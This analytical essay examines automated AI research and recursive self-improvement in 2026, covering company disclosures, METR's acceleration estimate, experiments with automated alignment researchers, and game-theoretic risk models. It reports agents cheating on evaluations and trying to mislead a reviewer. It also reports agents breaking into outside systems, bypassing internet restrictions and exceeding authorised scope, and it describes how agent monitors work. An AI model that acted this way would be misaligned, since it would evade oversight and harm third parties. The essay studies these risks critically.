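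In a footnote, Anthropic adds that it repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well. There the models did better only about 20% of the time. Suppose that these two rates held for all decisions, and that researchers go wrong in a share $p$ of them. The model would then beat the researcher more often than not only if

$$0.64p + 0.20(1-p) > 0.5$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 0.68. Few researchers go wrong that often, so the result shows that models are getting better at rescuing a stuck project, but not that they have better judgement overall.

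Counts of agents' working time are also easy to misread. As eWeek notes in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Anthropic published a similar figure in October. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, by August Anthropic's agents were working six hours for every hour worked by the employees directing them, but spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the six hours include this waiting, the agents were active for only about 1.2 hours per human hour.

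Anthropic's September post introduced a better measure, which the company plans to update regularly. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the measure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Using internal messages and documents, Anthropic estimated that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and found no work at AL5.

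The same post gave figures that help test the safety-use argument. During one week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. The share was about 12% for research carried out by AI. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company considers these figures conservative, because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capabilities equally.

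Anthropic's agents used a larger share of their computing power for safety than its research did as a whole. But most of the rest presumably went to making models more capable, and one week of data is too little to tell whether the safety share is growing. OpenAI gives no comparable figure in its post. A company that defends automated research as a way to improve safety should report this share regularly.

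The September figures also show that people check little of the agents' work. About 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main platform at any one time in August. A monitoring program screened each action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000, which came to more than 20,000 that month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person. Most of the supervision is therefore automated, so its value depends on how well the monitors work.

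### METR's estimate and what Anthropic removed

Outsiders usually cannot check such figures. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has had more access than most outsiders.

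In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR assessed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic's models had by then reached the top of most autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also objected that research could speed up substantially before AI had fully automated it. By August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe the speed had doubled.

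METR published its own estimate in November, after working with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with access to staff interviews, computing data and results from unreleased models. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and an overall range of 1.3 to 3.

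METR attributed about 80% of this acceleration to the use of AI in research rather than to faster growth in computing power. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the speed to about 1.7 times the old one, which fits Anthropic's August claim that the work was not yet moving twice as fast. But in informal polls, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. They were judging their own work, not the progress of the models, but the gap still suggests that staff surveys are a poor way to measure acceleration.

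Readers cannot check much of METR's estimate. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful for supporting its conclusions. Anthropic said the material might help other AI developers. This could be a safety concern as well as a commercial one, because details of how to speed up research would help others do the same. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

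Both companies have promised to disclose more. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and in September it said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised model behaviour, starting with six. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees. The METR study shows that evaluators with such access can produce a useful estimate, but that the public may not see the evidence for it.

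### Automated researchers that work on alignment

The safety-use argument would be stronger if automated researchers had already made models safer. Anthropic tested this twice in 2026. In the first experiment, published in April as *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to work out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

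The second experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), was broader. Agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 were given ten known faults to reduce, each in a small public model.

| Fault | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
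| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
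| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing its results. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, then read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks for that fault.

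For each benchmark $b$, the program calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score of 1 the training had closed. It combined the $n$ results with a geometric mean:

$$\left(\prod_{b=1}^{n} \frac{s_b-s_b^{\text{base}}}{1-s_b^{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $s_b$ is the trained model's score and $s_b^{\text{base}}$ is the untrained model's. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, this formula gives zero, whereas an ordinary average would give 60%. An agent therefore could not succeed by training for one test. The program also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

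The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, to tests with Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated conversations. These results are much better evidence than the Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination experiment, which used one fault and three tasks.

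### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten faults. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years in the field, and each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

Anthropic's website gives deception as an example, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. But the 20% is the average of six human proposals, while the 85% comes from the best of many attempts by the agents. Anthropic also writes there that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one, a much smaller lead.

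The researchers also could not test their ideas and revise them, as the agents did. On three faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, and the researchers had no chance to see those results and adjust their methods. The agents scored about 150 methods per fault and kept the best, so luck alone would have raised their result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge all this and do not treat the experiment as a direct comparison. They conclude that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine, at about $4 an hour in model use compared with the $150 an hour they paid the researchers.

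A smaller experiment is closer to the companies' hope that today's models will help align stronger ones. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap across all ten faults combined, using only about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure, but that procedure has to cover far more than ten faults. Sonnet 5 was also optimising its score on Petri, the tool behind the 65% figure, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The "weaker" model scored 156 on Epoch's capabilities index, only slightly below the 158 of the model it was training. The result is encouraging for small steps from one model to the next, but it provides little evidence about a supervisor that is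 far behind the model it trains.

### Cheating, unmeasured faults and what Anthropic released

Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%) of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about what it was doing (some attempts fell into more than one group). None of the 39 attempts became a reported method. Chen and colleagues found the cheating largely because the agents wrote about it in their reasoning, and they warn that a more determined agent might hide it.

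The main limit of the August study is that every fault in it already had benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that important parts of alignment research have no benchmarks and are hard for people to supervise. Automated researchers could then produce convincing work with systematic errors that nobody notices, even if no agent intends sabotage, and developers would wrongly believe that the next model was safe. The August study avoids this problem by design, so it can't show that agents would help with this harder work.

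Chen and colleagues made their claims more cautious after publication. They first presented the study on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". The abstract in an August PDF described the methods as "preserving general capability", which they later changed to "largely preserving". The blog version also said that an objective benchmark determined whether a fix worked. The later text refers to evaluations chosen in advance, which is more accurate because language models do some of the grading.

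Anthropic released the benchmarks and the code for running the agents so that others could use them to align their own models. The main text of the paper has no ethics or impact statement, although the release has an obvious dual use. Someone could replace the safety benchmarks with tests of coding or mathematics, and the agents would then search for ways to make a model more capable. They could also easily remove the monitor's ban on copying stronger models. The release probably added little risk, because several groups already had similar systems for capability work, but the paper could have included a statement making that argument.

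### What decided releases and pauses

For the companies' largest decisions of 2026, the public record points to policies, tests, incidents and one government order.

| Decision | What decided it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Revision of company policy |
| US government orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models | Government order |
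| OpenAI classes GPT-5.6 below High for AI self-improvement | Tests in the system card |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks in the summer | Security incident |
| OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra's cyber features | Threshold in company policy |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models in September | Security incident |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests |

In the public accounts of these decisions, no research paper's ethics statement plays any part. Such a statement could have influenced someone at a company without anyone recording it, but the companies have their own procedures and would not need one. There is also no account in which a threshold for AI self-improvement is the reason for holding a model back. OpenAI imposed its restrictions because of fears about cyberattacks and because agents went beyond what people had allowed them to do.

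OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, is the clearest example of a developer acting on a risk threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, and it moved work on the model into more secure environments before reaching a conclusion. OpenAI later classified Astra as Critical and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The public could still use the rest of the model.

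Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, dropping a planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. The self-improvement papers had warned about this fault. However, a developer can in principle still use a shelved model for its own research.

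In February, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June, the company offered to pause if others did. Under both the new policy and the offer, a model's danger alone would not be enough to make Anthropic stop.

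Governments can also decide who gets access. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that in June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns. The department did not define those concerns, so outsiders cannot tell whether automated research had anything to do with the order.

The summer pause came after OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In September the company again paused training of its most capable models. Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced the September pause to an agent that got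 around internet restrictions, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that probed US government websites.

OpenAI's own data show that restricting one model can have little effect on the pace of research. In the week after the August restrictions on Astra, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of that drop. If those two groups cover all the work OpenAI analysed, Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI progress should also cover what companies do with the computing power that new controls free up.

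## Does studying self-improvement reduce its risk? The dispute of 2026

Researchers who build self-improving systems often claim that studying them makes them less dangerous. In 2026 this claim became part of a public dispute about a workshop on recursively self-improving AI, which ICLR hosted in Rio de Janeiro in April. Foom, an online magazine, described it as a first formal workshop explicitly about the subject and reported that the organisers expected more than 500 people.

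### What the workshop asked for and accepted

In the official abstract on the ICLR (2026) conference site, the organisers asked how to build "algorithmic foundations for powerful and reliable self-improving AI systems". They wanted methods for designing, evaluating and governing such systems as they move from laboratories into products. They sorted contributions by five questions, none of them about safety: which part of the system changes, when it changes, what drives the change, where the system operates, and what evidence shows that it improved.

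The workshop's call for papers, on a separate site for ICLR (2026), adds the heading "alignment, security, and safety", with long-term stability and regression risk as examples. Regression risk is the danger that an update breaks something that used to work. A company selling the system would care about both, even if it never worried about losing control of it. The organisers also invited work on ways to undo a change, known as rollback. They required authors to disclose their funding and label AI-generated material, but their submission instructions did not ask for a discussion of possible harms.

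The organisers accepted 110 papers. ICLR's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists the titles of 106, omitting the four chosen as talks. Judging by title, only three of the 106 are mainly about safety. One studies reward hacking in self-improving code agents, one proposes safeguards for alignment during recursive self-improvement, and one tests how well a model's safety survives fine-tuning and tampering. A generous count would add a paper on social bias and three on making models forget specific data, making seven, or just under 7%.

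Relevant work isn't always apparent from a paper's title. According to ICLR's *Oral Session II* (2026), one of the four talks was on PostTrainBench, whose team had caught agents cheating. Many of the other papers, such as those on recommending products, scheduling power systems and estimating depth in video, pose little obvious danger. The low count matters more for the papers on automating AI research, which could speed up the whole field.

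### Krueger's charge and Zhuge's reply

Before the workshop, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and the research institute Mila, told Foom it was "unconscionable" that this research was happening. He complained that researchers were treating it like an obscure mathematics problem, which he thought showed how little the field cared about its effects on society.

Mingchen Zhuge of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, the workshop's main contact, agreed in an emailed reply that the organisers could have made the emphasis on safety clearer, and said nobody wants a stronger AI to get out of control. But he thought the field was at an early stage, when it should encourage a broad range of methods, and said safety research would be very welcome.

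Zhuge's reply is reasonable for a paper on product recommendations but weaker for one on automated research, where an early stage is also the easiest time to set expectations. The organisers could have asked for a paragraph in every automated research paper on what would happen if the method worked much better than expected. They did add safety to the call at some point, though it is unclear whether this was before or after Foom contacted them, and few of the accepted papers discussed it.

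Krueger's worry is common among researchers who have thought about the subject. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 interviews, participants said it would amplify other AI risks, and in 17 they feared that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it.

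Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through personal networks and recommendations, so the study can't be treated as a poll of the field. Krueger also co-wrote it. Still, the study suggests that the workshop's priorities could reflect doubt about the danger rather than indifference to harm. Academic participants were more sceptical of an intelligence explosion than company researchers, and one said that raising it could make colleagues think you were "a bit of a crackpot".

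### Clune's reasons for doing the work

Jeff Clune, whom the organisers listed among the workshop's speakers and panellists, works on self-improving AI even though he takes the danger seriously. He gives three reasons in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He thinks that superintelligent AI could cure diseases, create abundance and protect the environment, and that these benefits outweigh the risks. He believes that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should take part. He also thinks researchers can use the same methods to make AI safer, and cites his own work on systems that automatically search for surprising abilities and failures in AI models.

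The second reason needs more support. Even if someone is certain to build self-improving AI, the date is not fixed, and a later date would give people more time to prepare. Clune himself is unsure about the timing, and in July he put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*).

Clune also has a financial stake in the answer. He co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI and raised more than $650 million within a few months. He discloses this at the start of his essay, and he had warned about AI risk long before co-founding the company. In September, he and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and many universities urged governments to develop ways to slow and constrain automated AI research in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*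 (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

### Christiano's case for sharing what agents can do

In the 2023 essay that the Self-Taught Optimizer team cited, Paul Christiano argued in more detail that people should share information about what language model agents can and cannot do, because this significantly reduces risk even if it also attracts investment. He wanted this information to include test tasks, results, and small design improvements that are hard to separate from the results. He was defending work he had encouraged, since his organisation then housed the evaluation team that became METR.

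One of his reasons was that accurate information helps people respond. A developer that underestimates its model will protect it too little, and governments tend to act once a danger is widely accepted. He thought realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. As a "wild guess", he put the benefits of sharing at five to ten times the harm from faster progress.

He also thought agents built from readable steps were unusually safe for AI. If a scaffold splits a task into steps a person can follow, developers can reach a given level of ability with a weaker model and check more of what it does.

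His third reason was that if developers neglected agents, easy improvements would pile up, and somebody might make them all at once later, when models were more dangerous. Christiano guessed that speeding up progress by one day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day. He considered the later time more valuable because people would be working harder on safety by then.

Christiano's argument is a weaker defense of self-improvement research than it might seem. He was confident about sharing measurements but only tentatively positive about improving agents, and he strongly discouraged speeding up agents as a way to make AI safer. His essay supports publishing the Self-Taught Optimizer's sandbox counts much more clearly than publishing the optimizer itself.

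Two of Christiano's three reasons have also weakened since 2023. Developers now also improve agents by changing their weights, which people cannot read. His argument about timing applied to a neglected field, but investors and the largest AI companies no longer neglect agents, and he expected a smaller slowdown later where investment was already high. His argument about understanding has held up better. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that governments need far more data on automated research and that companies hold most of it.

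### Keeping people in the research

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, accept that autonomous self-improvement is dangerous and propose that developers instead build AI that is good at doing research with people. The AI would help researchers choose problems, design experiments, analyse errors and work on alignment, and developers would create new benchmarks to measure how well it collaborates. Both work at Meta, and Foerster previously helped develop The AI Scientist, which does research without people.

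They say this approach would be faster and safer. It would be faster because people and AI are currently good at different things. Researchers took many wrong turns before reaching past breakthroughs, such as training chatbots on human feedback, so a better research partner should shorten the search. It would be safer because people could see what was happening and steer it at every step.

The proposal is attractive, but it comes from a position paper with no experiment to support either claim. If the approach is faster, dangerous systems will also arrive sooner, and the extra safety has to make up for that. Weston and Foerster expect the end result to be a superintelligence that can improve itself, so people would still face that danger later.

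It is also unclear how long people would stay involved. One professor told Field and colleagues that once AI can run complete research cycles, people will become the bottleneck and companies will try to remove them. People can also stay involved in name only, by approving whatever the AI recommends. Researchers could test for this by planting faults in a project, then comparing how many faults people catch when they work alongside an AI with how many they catch when they only review its finished work.

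Weston and Foerster favour open publication. They accept "managed openness" where research could harm society, but warn that companies should not use fears of misuse to hide a commercial motive for secrecy.

### Conitzer's game

Other developers' plans also matter. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, November 2026) models the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a game between two parties, which could be companies or countries, that each decide whether to start. A party that starts gains a benefit of 1 for itself alone and causes expected damage $r$ to both.

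The outcome depends on whether a second process adds risk. If each process could cause its own disaster, two are twice as dangerous as one. But perhaps either both would end in disaster or neither would, for example because the same method is unsafe whoever uses it. A second process would then add no risk. The table gives one party's payoff under each assumption.

| Who starts | Risks add up | Risks do not add up |
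|---|---|---|
| Both parties | $1-2r$ | $1-r$ |
| Only this party | $1-r$ | $1-r$ |
| Only the other party | $-r$ | $-r$ |
| Neither party | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that the risks add up and $r$ is 3/4. If the other party holds back, starting yields 1/4 and holding back yields 0. If the other party starts, starting yields −1/2 and holding back yields −3/4. Each party therefore does better by starting, whatever the other does, yet both end up with −1/2 when they could have had 0 by holding back. This Prisoner's Dilemma arises whenever $r$ is between 1/2 and 1. Below that range both parties gain by starting, and above it neither should start, because the damage to itself exceeds its own benefit.

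If the two parties' risks do not add together, the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. When $r = 3/2$, a party that expects the other to hold back should also hold back, since starting would leave it worse off by 1/2. But if it expects the other to start, it will suffer the damage anyway, so it should start too and get the benefit. It is stable for both to hold back and also for both to start, but each is worse off if both start. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but each has reason to cooperate only if they trust the others to do the same.

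Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other loses nothing by doing the same. Conitzer thinks they could end up in this situation if they had always lit small candles and only large ones were now on sale. AI developers may similarly expect each other to continue because they always have. He thinks they should be able to coordinate on the safer choice.

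In the Stag Hunt, "they will do it anyway" is a good reason for a selfish party to start, because that party can gain a benefit at no extra risk. But starting does not lower the risk under either assumption. The argument therefore supports sharing in the gains, while Clune's case also requires that his company be more careful than whoever would otherwise build the technology. Conitzer's game cannot test that, because its two parties are equally dangerous.

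### A simple model of one study

Of these arguments, only Christiano's includes an estimate of whether a study lowers risk, and that estimate is a rough guess. A small model can show what such an estimate would need. The model is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from any of the works above.

Let $R$ be the risk of a serious AI disaster without the study. The study reveals a fault or a safeguard, and with probability $w$ somebody who can act on the finding does so. Acting on it cuts the risk by a fraction $m$. But the study also makes AI more capable, or makes a capability available to more people, and this raises the risk by a fraction $a$. When these fractions are small, the change in risk is about

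$$R(a - wm)$$

Suppose there is a 20% chance that anyone acts on the finding ($w = 0.2$) and that acting on it cuts the risk by 5% ($m = 0.05$). The expected reduction is then $0.2 \times 0.05$, or 1%. The study lowers the risk on balance only if faster or wider capability resulting from it adds less than 1% to the risk. If the initial risk $R$ is 10%, it falls to 9.95% when this increase, $a$, is 0.5%, and rises to 10.1% when $a$ is 2%.

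Whether the study helps or harms does not depend on $R$, so two people who disagree completely about how dangerous AI is could still agree about a particular paper. Someone who thinks the danger is great has more reason to care whether the study helps or harms, but not necessarily more reason to oppose it.

The value of $a$ is easier to picture as time. If each extra year of preparation would cut the risk by 10%, a study that brings dangerous systems forward by about 37 days raises the risk by about 1%, which cancels the benefit in the example. Hardly any single paper speeds up the field that much, but a 5% cut in the total risk is also far more than most papers could achieve. If $m$ is only 0.1%, speeding up progress by about 18 hours is enough to cancel the benefit.

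### When replaceability matters

Suppose that there is a probability $q$ that another group would soon publish the same study. The study then makes a difference only if that group would not have done so, and the expected change is

$$(1-q)R(a - wm)$$

If $q$ is 0.9, the harmful study in the example raises the risk from 10% to 10.01% instead of 10.1%. The likely replacement reduces the harm to a tenth but does not turn it into a benefit. It also reduces the benefit of a helpful study to a tenth, so an author cannot consistently say that the capability would have appeared anyway while taking full credit for the safety findings.

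The result can change if the replacement would be less careful. Suppose a careful team's study has an $a$ of 1.5% and an expected safety benefit of 1%, so on its own it raises the risk by 0.5%. A careless team would publish the same method but barely look for faults, so its study would have a benefit of only 0.2% and raise the risk by 1.3%. If the careful study would prevent the careless one, going ahead lowers the risk when the chance of a careless replacement is above $0.5/1.3$, or about 38%.

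This is the strongest version of Clune's second reason, but it works only if careful work replaces less careful work. Publishing a method often prompts more work instead. ByteDance and university researchers used PostTrainBench as a target for training better agents, and Weco used MLE-bench to show that its self-improvement loop worked. A careful company could also attract competitors by showing investors that the approach pays. To support this argument, a team would need to name the less careful work it expects to displace and explain why that work would stop.

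Shevlane and Dafoe's rule for the whole field addresses the combined effect of many groups' choices, while the formula above gives the effect of one group's choice if everyone else's plans stay the same.

### The other three arguments

The limited-scope argument mostly concerns harm during the experiment, which the model leaves out. A sandbox can stop an agent from damaging somebody's computer, but it does not affect $a$, which depends on what other people do with the published method. To show that $a$ is small, authors would need evidence that the method does not work well elsewhere. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents papers instead present transfer to new models or tasks as a success.

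For many papers, a low $a$ is still plausible. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes bounded refinement, such as a model checking and correcting its own answers, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, and treats their risks as different. This distinction supports Zhuge's relaxed view of much of the workshop, but not of the papers that help agents do AI research.

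The early-observation argument is about $w$ and $m$. Studies since the Self-Taught Optimizer have found many real faults, but these findings reduce risk only if $w$ is above zero. OpenAI uses a version of PostTrainBench in which cheating scores zero, which is one sign that developers use such work. Nobody has counted how often published faults lead to a new safeguard.

Secrecy probably keeps $w$ low. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models internal if they can do AI research, and only a fifth expected a public release. If the half are right, outsiders will study weaker systems than the ones companies use internally, and the public may never learn about faults that companies find in those models.

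Governments could change this. Chan and colleagues propose standard reports on automated research and on incidents involving internal systems. Almost all the interviewed researchers favoured some form of transparency, but they disagreed about fixed "red lines", which would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One objection was that the more precisely someone defines a red line, the less closely it matches the danger people have in mind. In the model, if a reporting law doubled $w$ to 0.4, the study in the example could raise the risk by up to 2% through faster progress and still do no net harm. The law would bring the same gain to all studies of this kind at once.

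According to the safety-use argument, $m$ could be large because the same methods can produce safeguards. Anthropic's agents did reduce ten known faults in small models. But safeguards have to arrive in time, and Chan and colleagues explain why this may be harder in some fields than in others. In computer security, AI could speed up both attacks and repairs. In biology, it could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to people one at a time.

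Conitzer thinks some help from AI is useful, but that fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction, because building the automated researcher is itself alignment research. It would be the last piece people did themselves, and they would have to get it right without the automated researcher's help.

Some safety research may also raise $a$. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, told Schlak that the real obstacle to autonomous systems is verification, because AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reaches a similar conclusion. Better verification would help people catch a cheating agent, but a self-improving loop also needs it to choose the right changes. A paper on verification could therefore make each system less dangerous and bring stronger systems sooner, so its authors should not assume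 that $a$ is zero because their purpose was safety.

### Which numbers the evidence can supply

The evidence says something about every input, but it does not provide a usable value for any of them.

| Input | Evidence so far | What researchers still need |
|---|---|---|
| $R$, risk without the study | Most interviewed researchers consider it serious | An agreed description of the disaster and its probability |
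| $a$, added risk from capability | Some methods work on new models and tasks, and other teams build on them | How much sooner, or to how many more people, a dangerous capability becomes available |
| $w$, chance that someone acts | OpenAI adapted an outside benchmark for a system card | The share of published findings that lead to a safeguard |
| $m$, reduction if someone acts | Agents reduced known faults in small models; a written warning failed to stop sandbox avoidance | The effect on serious harm from the strongest systems |
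| $q$, chance of a replacement | Outsiders replicated GPT-2 within months | Other teams' unpublished plans and precautions |

Of these, $w$ would be the easiest to measure. Researchers could list the faults reported in self-improvement papers over several years, then ask developers which ones they had tested for or fixed, and whether they did so because of the paper. Companies might exaggerate how much they had done, but auditors could check some of the answers against records of code changes.

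Estimating $m$ is harder because people disagree about what they are trying to prevent. In October 2026, at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. The proposals ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to understanding how to align much more advanced systems. He thinks they varied so widely because the participants imagined different outcomes. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI, others an AI that controls factories and robots, and others an AI whose thinking people could not follow at all. Better computer security could help a great deal in the first case but very little in the last.

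### Benefits are a separate question

A study that raises the risk of disaster could still be worth doing. If it helps scientists cure a common disease sooner, some people would accept a small extra risk. But the cure does not lower the risk, and an ethics statement that counts it as a safety benefit makes the study look safer than it is. Clune keeps the two kinds of benefit apart, giving cures and abundance as one reason and safer AI as another. Chan and colleagues also discuss benefits and risks separately, and say an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades.

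This affects how readers should judge the claim that benefits outweigh risks. A team that expects its study to reduce risk needs evidence about $a$, $w$ and $m$. A team that expects to raise the risk slightly, but thinks the cures are worth it, needs to estimate how much sooner the cures would arrive and how much of that speedup depends on its own work. It also has to say who would benefit and who would bear the risk. In Conitzer's game, the party that starts gets the whole benefit but both parties suffer the damage, so the other party learns very little from the starter's judgement that the benefits are worth the risk.
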